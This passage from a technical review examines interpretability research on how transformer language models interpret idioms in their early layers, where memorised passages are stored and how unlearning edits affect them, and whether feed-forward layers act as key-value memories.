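In the main experiment, Oh and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing feed-forward layers 0 to 2 lowered *F* by 0.25 to 0.57 and raised *L* by 0.18 to 0.37. Replacing attention layers 0 to 3 had similar effects, and the contrast was greatest at layer 1, where *F* fell by 0.36 and *L* rose by 0.43 in the preprint. A revision from January 2026 gives 0.30 and 0.16. From layer 4 on, replacing either kind of output changed almost nothing.

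If the revised figures are differences in probability, as the definitions imply, the literal words gained only about half the probability that the figurative words lost, and words in neither set gained the rest.

The same intervention did much less damage to the paraphrases. Their largest fall was 0.08 for attention layers 0 to 2 and 0.11 for feed-forward layers 1 and 2, compared with 0.36 for the idioms in both cases. Feed-forward layer 0 mattered for every kind of sentence, so we can learn little about idioms from its effect.

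The control doesn't show that these layers treat idioms differently from other stored phrases. A model doesn't need to join the words in "kick the container" early, because later tokens can attend to "kick" and "container" separately. Names such as "Princess of Wales" would be a stricter control, because a model also has to join their words but they have no figurative meaning. If removing layer 1 attention damaged names as much as idioms, the layer would be joining familiar phrases in general.

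Oh and colleagues also infer from the flat results after layer 4 that later tokens no longer use the vectors at the idiom's positions. Their ablation can't show this, because it removes only what one layer adds and leaves the rest of the residual stream available. In another of their experiments, *L* fell at layers 11 and 13 when they stopped the last token of the sentence from attending to the idiom, which suggests that later tokens do still use those vectors.

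### Moving the figurative reading into another sentence

To find the attention heads involved, the researchers removed heads one at a time and selected 20 whose removal both lowered *F* and raised *L*. Of these "idiomatic heads", 18 are in layers 0 to 2 and the other two are in layer 4. They also listed 20 heads whose removal strengthened the figurative reading. Half of those are also in layers 0 to 2, so the first layers contain heads that promote each reading.

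The researchers then used patching to test whether the idiomatic heads and the early feed-forward layers could bring the figurative reading into a sentence that lacked it. They copied these components' activations from the run on "He would kick the bucket because he was so" into the run on "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, *F* rose by 0.51 and *L* fell by 0.92. When they copied the activations of randomly chosen heads and feed-forward layers instead, *F* rose by only 0.07, but *L* fell by 1.83.

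The chosen components therefore carry information about the figurative meaning that random ones mostly lack. Oh and colleagues suggest that *L* falls more because the literal reading depends on many unspecialised heads. The random components may also differ from the chosen ones in depth. Of the 20 random heads the paper lists, 17 are above layer 2, so random components from layers 0 to 2 would make a fairer comparison.

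The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than their sizes, which are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain what scale they are on. A fall of 1.83 can't be a difference between two probabilities, since that can't exceed 1.

### Two routes to the next word

The figurative meaning supplied by the early layers still has to reach the last token, "so", where the model predicts the reason. Oh and colleagues looked for it at "because", the first token after the idiom. They tested whether idioms with similar vectors there also had similar figurative or literal paraphrases, as measured with a separate text-embedding model. After layer 4, the vectors at "because" matched the figurative paraphrases better than the literal ones.

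Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the vector at "because" with one from another sentence and measured how the scores for the original idiom changed.

| Source of the new vector at "because" | Largest change in *F* | Change in *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative paraphrase | +0.01 | none |
| Literal paraphrase | about −0.09 | +0.22 |
| Sentence with a different idiom | −0.09 | no significant change |

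The last row is the most informative, because a vector from a different idiom contains neither reading of "kick the bucket". The figurative reading weakened while the literal one stayed about the same, so the literal reading must have another way to reach the last token. Consistent with this, blocking attention from "because" to the idiom lowered *F* and raised *L*, while blocking it from the last token lowered *L* in two layers and hardly changed *F*.

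Oh and colleagues conclude that the figurative meaning travels mainly through "because", while the literal meaning can pass directly from the idiom's words to the last token. But "because" also carries some of the literal meaning, since replacing its vector with the one from a different idiom raised the probability of that idiom's own literal words. The fall of 0.09 is also small compared with the effect of removing early layers. Some of the figurative meaning may reach "so" through "he" and "was", which can attend to the idiom too, or may leave "because" before the layer at which the researchers replace its vector.

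All these sentences can be read figuratively or literally. The version published in 2026, *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, adds tests in which earlier context shows which meaning is intended. The model already uses this context in its first layer. If the context conflicts with the retrieved meaning, later layers adjust the interpretation. For example, if a story about an angry farmer in a barn comes before "kick the bucket", the early layers may still supply "die", which later layers then have to correct. The finding that little happens after layer 4 therefore applies to idioms without such context.

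### Exchanging near-synonyms

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examines the early layers in more detail, using Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of 8 attention heads each. It compares an idiom, such as "That was a piece of cake", with a version that contains a near-synonym, "That was a slice of cake". The literal meaning hardly changes, but the figurative one disappears. The replacement word must have an embedding similar to the original's, fit the same grammar and break the idiom. For "kicked the bucket", "booted the bucket" is suitable, but "kicks the bucket" is not because it keeps the figurative meaning.

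Gomes also chose a plain sentence for each idiom's meaning, here "That was easy", and measured how similar the vectors at the last token were after each layer ℓ:

similarity(ℓ) = cos(*h*_ℓ at "cake", *h*_ℓ at "easy")

By layer 4 (counting from 0), the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and at most about 0.45 for the altered versions. The gap grew little after that, so Gomes takes layer 4 as the point by which the model has the figurative meaning. For three of the eight idioms in the study, this point is layer 5.

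A model's vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, so only the gap between the two versions is informative. The 0.45 doesn't mean that "a slice of cake" is nearly half as easy as "a piece of cake". Even the gap might partly reflect something other than ease, because "That was easy" judges an event, while "That was a slice of cake" identifies an object. Comparing the results with those for "That was hard" would show whether the vector at "cake" represents ease or just a judgement.

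### Which connections the idiom needs

To find out how the figurative meaning arises, Gomes used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces the information passing along a single connection between components. The search starts with the model's run on the idiom and works backwards from the layer at which the meaning is present:

1. Replace one connection's activation with the corresponding one from the near-synonym run.
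2. Measure how much the similarity to "That was easy" changes.
3. Restore the connection if the change exceeds a small threshold (0.003 to 0.010), and otherwise leave it replaced.
4. Continue with the next connection.

The remaining connections form a circuit for that near-synonym. Gomes repeated the search with two replacements for each of the idiom's two main words and merged the four circuits.

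For "a piece of cake", tokens exchanged information only in layers 0 to 2, but the figurative meaning did not appear until layers 3 and 4. Gomes suggests that attention heads leave information in the residual stream until later layers process it. Each head writes to only 256 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, which leaves room for the information to persist. The search covered only connections between different tokens, so it couldn't identify the components that turn this information into a figurative meaning, though feed-forward layers are the obvious candidates.

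The depth agrees with Busigin and Pinter's results for split words in the same model (layers 2 to 5). Gomes found that in seven of the eight idioms, the model combined information from different tokens only at the last one, while in "a piece of cake", one head at "of" contributed too. Waiting for the last token makes sense because it would avoid unnecessary computation when "a piece of" isn't followed by "cake". However, the measure uses only the vector at the last token, so it would miss any computation at "of" that doesn't affect "cake".

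### Idiom heads without an idiom direction

A few heads mattered for several idioms, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". The table shows how much the similarity to the plain sentence fell when the search replaced a head's contribution. Each head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer. A dash means the paper lists no effect above 0.01.

| Idiom | Head 1.2 | Head 1.3 | Head 1.5 | Head 2.0 |
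|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
| faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

Head 2.0 is the clearest example and affects six idioms. All six consist of a verb or preposition, then "the" or "your", then a noun, and the two idioms the head doesn't affect have a different form. The head may therefore connect nouns to the verbs or prepositions before them, whether or not the phrase is an idiom.

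Gomes tested whether the head detects idioms by a common feature. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. If idioms shared a direction in the space of these vectors, "bucket" should match "missed" or "faced" about as well as it matches "kicked". Across four idioms of the form "He kicked the bucket", the product averaged 76 for the correct pairs and about 20 for the mismatched ones. The head seems to have learned particular word pairs, like the first-layer heads that Kamoda and colleagues examined, which match "Einstein" with "Albert".

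Head 2.0 also responds to some variants of the idiom. "Bucket" matched "kicked" at 72, and "buckets" and "pail" averaged 66. The head would therefore respond to "kicked the pail" almost as strongly as to the idiom, and other components would have to tell them apart. Replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" lowered the average to 28. Gomes didn't test common literal phrases, such as "opened the door". If the head matched "door" with "opened" just as strongly, it would be a head for familiar word pairs in general.

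A model can still have a common direction for figurative language elsewhere. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked models to label sentences such as "The wit is dry" as literal or metaphoric. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could switch the label in about 79% of cases using a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream at layer 11. This doesn't conflict with Gomes's result, because Li and colleagues removed idioms from their metaphorical nouns and the prompt explicitly asked whether the sentence was a metaphor. A model might retrieve each idiom separately and only later represent what figurative sentences have in common.

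### Augmented reception

Some words affected the figurative meaning without passing much information directly to the last token. Gomes replaced "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a" or "this", which changed the queries at "bucket" in heads 2.0 and 1.5, both of which attend strongly to "kicked". The model then connected "bucket" with "kicked" less readily. The word "bucket" itself had not changed, so its queries could differ only because an earlier layer had already brought in information about the word before it.

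Gomes calls this "augmented reception" and suggests that it helps the model use attention efficiently. At "cake", for instance, a head can attend less to "slice" than to "piece" and more to other words in the text. Elhage and colleagues had already described the general mechanism, in which one head's output changes a later head's query, and called it Q-composition. Gomes's examples show it in idioms, but the gain in efficiency remains a conjecture.

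### What the two studies establish together

The studies used different models and interventions, yet both found that attention gathers the information for a figurative reading in the first few layers, and that a small set of heads contributes to many idioms. They differ slightly on the timing. In Llama, removing feed-forward layers 0 to 2 weakened the figurative reading, whereas in Gemma the figurative meaning became visible only in layers 3 and 4. Both results can hold within one model, since an early feed-forward layer can prepare information that later layers need.

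The two papers also measure different things. Oh and colleagues' scores measure the effect on the model's predictions and separate the figurative reading from the literal one, but they are taken several tokens after the idiom. Gomes's similarity locates the change at the idiom's last token, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that change to predict anything, and it doesn't score the literal reading separately. A useful next step would be to remove Gomes's idiom heads and measure *F* and *L* in Gemma.

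Both studies define an idiom's meaning by a paraphrase, which may miss part of the meaning or add to it. For example, "He died" lacks the flippant tone of "He kicked the bucket". Gomes examined eight English idioms in one model, chose the thresholds partly by judgement, and notes that the final, simplified circuits do not in general reproduce the model's behaviour. Oh and colleagues tested more idioms, and their revised paper adds checks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5, but most of their detailed evidence comes from one model with about 1 billion parameters.

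Neither study tests whether a model can complete an idiom. The prompts always contain the whole idiom, and the words that Oh and colleagues score are reasons for the event, not parts of the idiom. They nevertheless present their result as consistent with Haviv and colleagues' finding that models retrieve idioms in early layers, although that study had models predict an idiom's missing last word. Completing an idiom and interpreting it may both depend on early layers without using the same components. One could check this by removing the idiomatic heads while the model reads "He would kick the" and measuring whether "bucket" becomes less likely.

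## Where longer memorised passages are recalled

To complete an idiom, a model has to recall one word. To recite a paragraph, it has to get dozens of tokens right in a row. After each prediction the model adds the new token to the text and runs through its layers again, so the probability of reciting a passage is a product:

*p*(passage) = *p*(*x*₁ | prefix) × *p*(*x*₂ | prefix, *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ | prefix, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

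The model therefore does not recall a whole passage at any single layer. It could still recall each token in its early layers, but it may not need memory to predict some tokens, and the words that identify the passage may be far back in the text.

### Memorised paragraphs in a small model

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens each from the Pile, the public text collection used to train the model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and let it generate the next 50, always taking the most probable token. It reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 passages, which became the memorised set. For 12,422 passages it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens, and these became the comparison set.

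The memorised passages include boilerplate such as newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and code for web pages. The most frequent passage in the collection occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

To find the weights involved, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. They scored each component, such as one head's value matrix, by its largest gradient:

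score = max |∂*L*/∂θ| over the component's weights θ

The gradients were larger for the comparison passages because the model predicts these worse. For memorised passages, a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers, in both attention and feed-forward components. Passages that the model partly reproduced showed an intermediate pattern.

Stoehr and colleagues regard this as consistent with the idiom study, but a large gradient shows only that the prediction is sensitive to a weight, not that the weight stores the passage. The two sets also differ in more than memorisation. Boilerplate and code may produce unusual gradients even when a model hasn't memorised them. A better control would be a set of equally formulaic passages that the model doesn't reproduce.

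### The rare-token head

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from 0) stood out from the other components. When the model generates the first new token, this head attends to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attend mostly to punctuation and common words. The researchers ranked the tokens of each prefix by their frequency in the corpus and added up the head's attention to each rank. Rarer tokens received more attention, with a correlation of −0.97 between frequency and attention.

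Rare words help identify a passage, because far fewer passages contain "Subscribe" than "of". Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may build a signature of the passage from its rare words and use it to look up the rest. Their correlation covers all the passages, not just the memorised ones, so the head seems to collect rare tokens in any text. It could supply the signature without storing any of the continuation. The first-layer head that Kamoda and colleagues linked to the joining of tokens also favours rare ones.

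A second experiment tested how much the continuation depends on single words. The researchers replaced one prefix token at a time with a random one and counted how many tokens the model still got right before its first mistake. In one passage, replacing "email" lowered this count by 45, although the word was about 20 tokens before the continuation. On average, tokens near the end of the prefix mattered more, and memorised passages were harder to disrupt than non-memorised ones.

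Counting only up to the first mistake can exaggerate how much a changed prefix disrupts recall. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" after the prefix was changed. This counts as a failure at the first token, even though the model then recited the rest of the sign-up form word for word. In other examples, it produced a different but plausible text, such as a new description of a newsletter.

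The evidence for the head itself is mixed. It had the highest gradient scores, but activation patching between the original and disrupted prefixes pointed to other components.

### Larger models

The most recent of these studies confirms that lower layers are important in bigger models too, but it does not confirm the role of a single head. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they took 64 passages whose next 32 tokens it could reproduce from a 32-token prefix, and 64 for which it could not. They left out code and repetitive text, so the memorised passages were closer to ordinary prose than those in the GPT-Neo study.

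They simulated a training step on each passage at many points in training and estimated how much each weight's change would alter the loss:

influence = −‖gradient‖ × ‖update‖ × cos(angle between them)

Training on a passage helped the model predict it through changes across the network, but the effect peaked in the lower layers. The model also tended to forget in these layers. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, training on other text interfered with the model's memory of frequently repeated passages mainly in layers 0 to 3. This may explain why the model has to be trained on those passages repeatedly to retain them.

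The researchers then set the most influential weights to zero. Removing about 2 in every 100,000 weights outside the embeddings stopped Pythia 1B from reproducing the passages, while the loss on the comparison passages changed by less than 0.1. They had chosen the weights using the same passages, so this doesn't show that the weights would matter for other passages.

In the same model, removing head 0 in layer 0 left only 6 of the 64 passages intact. It also raised the loss on comparison passages by about 0.25, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 22% on average (geometric mean). A similar search in models of 1.4 billion parameters and above found no such head. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. They identified head 0 by the effect of removing it, not by what it attends to, so it may not be a larger model's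 version of the rare-token head.

General damage can look like a loss of memory when the test requires an exact match. Suppose an intervention leaves each token with a 95% chance of staying correct, independently of the others. The model would still complete 95% of the idioms it knew, but would recite only 19% of 32-token passages and 8% of 50-token ones. Even tiny numerical differences may change the result. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the recitations that an earlier study had recorded for the same models, and they suspect that differences in hardware and implementation were the cause.

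### Tokens that need no memory

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a recited passage comes from ordinary language ability. They continued training Pythia models from saved checkpoints in two versions. One was trained on data that repeatedly included passages absent from the original training data, and the control was trained on the same data without those passages.

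In the 160-million-parameter models, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other version had memorised. These tokens can't be used to locate the memory, because a model can predict them without it. The share is probably higher for normal prose, since some of the passages were shuffled words, which are hard to guess.

Five of the six checkpoints tested memorised longer stretches of normal text than of shuffled text. If a model looked up each passage by a unique signature, shuffled text ought to be easier to memorise, because its word sequences are very unusual. The models seem to store normal passages partly by relying on language patterns they have already learned.

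To find what triggers a memorised passage, Huang and colleagues then replaced the vector at one prefix position and layer with one from a random text while the model generated the passage, and checked whether the next token changed. Fewer tokens depended on the prefix later in the passage. Some depended on grammar instead, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. The tokens that did depend on the prefix mostly relied on vectors from the middle layers, and no single vector determined the whole continuation.

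A token that doesn't depend on the prefix may still come from memory. By the twentieth token, the model has generated 19 tokens of the passage, which may be enough to identify it. Each recalled token can help trigger the next. Replacing one vector at a time would also miss information that several positions share.

The start of the text may also have a special role. *Apertus*, a 2025 report on two open models, cites a study that found recall to be strongest from the first tokens in the context and weaker as the prefix moves further from the start. Both models were trained with a loss that leaves out selected tokens, so they never learn an unbroken sequence. Neither recited test passages it had seen up to 128 times, even with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. The report suggests that the gaps prevent long-range links to the opening tokens, but the gaps should also interrupt any chain in which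 each token triggers the next.

### Comparing models with and without the memory

Because the two versions in the Huang study are almost identical, the researchers could move activations between them. For each attention or feed-forward layer in the 12-layer models, they measured how often the control produced the memorised token under three conditions. In the first, *p*_out, the control received the layer's output from the version that had seen the passage. In the second, *p*_in, it received only the layer's input and computed the output with its own weights. The third, *p*_none, was a baseline without either. They then calculated

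*R* = (*p*_in − *p*_none) / (*p*_out − *p*_none)

If *R* is near 100%, the control's weights work about as well, so the layer probably learned nothing specific to the passage. *R* was above 50% for most layers. It was only about 30% for feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, so Huang and colleagues consider these layers likely to hold memorised information.

This is better evidence for early storage than the gradients, because the memorised passages are almost the only difference between the two versions. But *R* covers only the next token, and even in these layers the control's weights account for about a third of the effect. Replacing the activations of one layer almost never made the control produce four memorised tokens in a row. The low layers seem to contain more of the passage-specific information than the others, but not all of it.

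### Different tasks and different kinds of text

Other forms of memorisation aren't always concentrated in the early layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks after giving 15% of the examples wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. They then used four methods to look for the layers responsible, including swapping layers with a model that had learned the correct labels.

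On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, swapping the first layer removed about 20% of the memorised labels, while swapping any other single layer removed almost none. Swapping the first three layers removed about half, and the first six about 80%. The four methods did not always agree, but together they indicated that the model moves towards the wrong label gradually, over many layers. The better a model generalised on a task, the more its deeper layers contributed to memorisation. A wrong label is a single arbitrary answer rather than a sequence of words, so this result limits general claims about memorisation more than claims about passages.

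An informal experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, suggests that where recall happens also depends on the type of text. For each of about 40 prompts of three types, the experimenter added noise to one token, then restored the correct vector at one position and layer at a time. In the earlier layers, restoring the vector at the noisy token brought back the right prediction. From a certain depth, restoring the vector at the last token worked instead, so the relevant information must have moved to the last token by then.

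| Type of prompt | Example | Layers where the information moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strings | ".co." → "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Fixed English phrases | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
| Facts | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

The order fits the idea that models complete fixed phrases earlier than they recall facts. But the prompts also differ in length and in how confidently the model completes them. A few checks suggested that length made little difference, while confidence was harder to separate from memorisation. The layers also show when information reaches the last token, which isn't necessarily when the model retrieves the answer. Part of the delay may arise because GPT-2 joins tokens slowly. The experimenter also proposed, as speculation, that early layers handle syntax and multi-token words and later ones build up richer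 concepts.

### Edits that work in late layers

Two studies from 2025 found effective edits in much later layers than one would expect if early layers store memorised passages. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes one of them, in which Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's performance. *Guess or Recall?* argues that the apparent conflict with the early-layer results calls for analysing each form of memorisation separately.

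The other study, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), chose weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss bends sharply in a few directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that most texts use remain curved. Removing the flattest directions should therefore affect memorised passages more than general abilities.

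For a weight matrix *W*, the method estimates curvature from two averages, *A* = mean(*aa*ᵀ) over the inputs *a*, and *G* = mean(*gg*ᵀ) over the gradients *g* at the output. If *A* has eigenvectors *v*ⱼ with eigenvalues *μ*ⱼ, and *G* has eigenvectors *u*ᵢ with eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ, then

*W* = Σ (*u*ᵢᵀ *W* *v*ⱼ) *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, and the curvature of component *ij* ≈ *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The share of memorised passages that the model continued exactly for 48 tokens fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The researchers also tested famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, and the share whose last eight tokens the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

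Only 8.8% of the edited model's continuations of the memorised passages were at least three-quarters correct, so the errors usually went beyond single tokens, although one early mistake can change the rest of a continuation. The edit also made the model somewhat worse in general, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. The model kept 74–86% of its accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory and 93–99% when the prompt contained the answer.

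These results concern which layers are best to edit, so they don't replace the evidence for early layers. Merullo and colleagues tried various early, middle and late layers and chose the combination that best suppressed recitation without harming the model too much. Editing early layers might remove a passage just as well but damage more of the processing that every text needs. The late layers may also be needed to turn stored information into the next token, so breaking them could stop the recitation even if the information remains in the model.

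The idiom ablations are consistent with this, even though damage to the upper layers mostly lowered the ending's probability without changing the prediction. Small drops in probability rarely change a single prediction, but they are much more likely to cause a mistake somewhere in 48 tokens.

### Whether erased text is still stored

Several steps have to succeed for a model to recite a passage, and disrupting any of them can stop it. Stopping recitation by changing certain weights therefore doesn't show that those weights stored the passage. Stoehr and colleagues fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients, using an objective that made memorised passages less likely while preserving the model's other continuations. This suppressed the memorised passages better than fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. They interpret this as support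 for their localisation. But they had selected the weights where small changes would most affect this objective, so fine-tuning those weights should work wherever the passages were stored.

Huang and colleagues tested whether this method and two others had removed the text from GPT-Neo 125M. After the unlearning, they tried about a thousand variants of each prompt, some shorter or longer than the original and others with words replaced by similar ones. The table shows how many of 50 tokens the model still recited on average when given the best variant for each passage.

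| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shorter or longer prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning of selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removal of neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the first two methods, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. The comparison somewhat favours the variants, because the best of a thousand attempts will usually beat a single one, and the longer prompts contained up to 20 tokens of the continuation. Still, a model is very unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens of a passage it no longer stores. The fine-tuning had mostly weakened the link between one particular prompt and the passage. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test with shifted prompts on their own edit, and the average length recited rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories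 completely.

A part of the model can change a lot in training and still be a poor place to erase a memorised passage. In the Pythia models, training on memorised passages changed the input embeddings more than any other group of weights. But when Eichin and colleagues removed the most influential embedding weights, both the model's recitation and its general predictions broke down. They conclude that the large changes were a by-product of training and not a causal part of the memory. The result may also mean that so many texts depend on the embeddings that nobody can remove one passage from them without affecting others.

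Research on facts has separated the two questions more directly. Dankers and Titov cite a study by Hase and colleagues, who found that the success of an edit was unrelated to whether a standard localisation method had selected the edited layer. A similar test for passages could use Huang and colleagues' two versions of Pythia, copying the weights of layers 1 to 4 from the version trained on a passage into the control and checking whether the control then reproduced the passage. If it did, those layers would contain what the control lacked. If it reproduced the passage only when the late layers were copied too, the memory would depend on weights in both early and late layers.

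## Whether early layers look phrases up or compose them

Whether early layers look phrases up or compute a result from the parts depends partly on what counts as a lookup. Researchers use "lookup" for at least three different things.

In an exact lookup, a key returns its stored value and anything else returns nothing. "Play it by" would return "ear", and "play that by" would return nothing useful. Some researchers have built tables of this kind into models, indexed by hashed phrases. In a soft lookup, the model compares the input with all the keys and adds up the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match. "Play that by" would then return a weaker "ear", mixed with values stored for similar phrases. Other researchers use "lookup" for any case where the result depends only on the phrase and not on the text before it. This definition doesn't specify how the model gets the result,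 so a model that worked out the meaning of "a small hole" from "small" and "hole" would also qualify if it ignored the earlier text.

A model composes a result if it applies a rule that works just as well for new combinations of tokens. Soft lookup can resemble composition because it sums many partial matches, which gives some answer for any input. The best evidence of stored phrases would therefore be an effect that appears for familiar combinations but not for unfamiliar combinations of the same tokens.

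### The key-value account

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the feed-forward formula as a sum of value vectors *v*ᵤ, each weighted by its neuron's activation:

*m*ᵤ = max(0, *x* · *k*ᵤ + *b*ᵤ)

The constant *b*ᵤ, which they leave out for simplicity, sets the neuron's threshold. In the memory networks that inspired this reading, a softmax makes the weights add up to 1. A feed-forward layer has no such limit, so hundreds of neurons can be strongly active at once.

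Gurnee and colleagues give an example of how a neuron could store a fact about a phrase. Its key is the sum of the features for "Eiffel" and "Tower", and its value is a feature for being in Paris. Suppose each feature has a strength of 1 when its word is fully present, the threshold constant is −1, and the value vector adds 4 units of "in Paris":

| Input at the current token | "Eiffel" | "Tower" | Activation | "In Paris" added |
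|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gustave Eiffel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water Tower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, with "Eiffel" only partly copied by attention | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The neuron acts as an exact lookup in the first three rows. In the last row, it acts as a soft lookup because a feature arrives at less than full strength, which may happen when attention is divided among several words.

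Early layers may represent a phrase with a combination of neurons rather than a single dedicated one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge in transformers, distinguishes two versions of the key-value account. In the first, each neuron has its own key and value, while in the second, the activations of the whole layer form a single key, which the output matrix maps to a value. The second version fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers represent compounds through combinations of neurons.

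The formula alone is not evidence of stored phrases. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that any linear layer trained by gradient descent has an equivalent key-value form. Each training step changes the weights by a product of an error signal *e*ₜ and the input *x*ₜ, so the trained layer computes

*W* *x* = *W*₀ *x* + Σₜ *e*ₜ (*x*ₜ · *x*)

where *W*₀ holds the weights before training. The training inputs serve as keys and the error signals as values, even if the layer has learned a completely general rule. To find out whether a layer stores phrases, researchers have to examine what its keys respond to.

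### What the keys in lower layers respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten random neurons in each layer and found the 25 text beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron.

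In layers 1 to 9 (counting from 1), most of the patterns were shallow, such as a word or word sequence repeated across texts. The texts that activated a neuron often shared only their last word. One neuron in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. From layer 10 on, most patterns were semantic, such as texts about television shows. In a test on 1,600 neurons, removing the last token of a text reduced the activation more than removing the first, and this effect was weaker in the upper layers.

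These results support the idea that lower layers detect word patterns, but a neuron that responds to texts ending in "press" detects a word and is not a key for a phrase. The method also shows only which texts activate a neuron most strongly. The neuron may respond more weakly to many unrelated texts, and in a soft lookup those responses also affect the result.

The stored values are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's value vector by the output matrix and checked whether the top token matched the word following the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. The researchers suggest that lower layers may use different coordinates. Anything a lower layer retrieves for "play it by" probably doesn't directly raise the logit of "ear".

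Most of the layers' outputs also clearly combined contributions from many neurons. A typical text activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token. When at least one neuron's top token did match the layer's, 60% of the predictions were common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the texts had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, which could naturally include short idioms. However, the paper doesn't say how frequent short texts and common words were in the whole sample, so these percentages are weak evidence of caching. The study supports soft lookup much better than exact lookup.

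### Neurons and features for particular tokens

Some neurons come close to having an exact key. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found token detectors, which are neurons that respond to one to five particular tokens regardless of what comes before them. To qualify, a neuron must activate at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and those tokens must account for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons. A neuron's tokens are mostly variants of a single word, such as capitalised and lowercase versions, so these neurons respond to words rather than phrases.

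Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's vectors as sums of a few learned features, show a similar emphasis on single tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens most commonly activate the features in early layers, while pairs of tokens do so in later layers, where attention has probably gathered information from earlier words. An early-layer vector at "security" may therefore mostly represent "security" itself, with a smaller part that depends on the preceding "social".

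To show that a feature detects a phrase, researchers have to rule out that it detects just one of the words. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes such a test for 1,500 word pairs, including "social security". Each pair has 3,200 examples. Half contain both words, a quarter contain the second word without the first, and a quarter contain the first word followed by something else. The researchers also take the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and count how many contain the pair. A feature that did well on both measures would be a good candidate for a phrase key.

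The paper compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly argues that a feed-forward layer's own neurons can be about as meaningful as learned features. If so, studying individual keys could reveal more than the evidence for superposition suggests, although a meaningful neuron may still respond to a topic rather than a particular phrase.

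### How a model retrieves an athlete's sport

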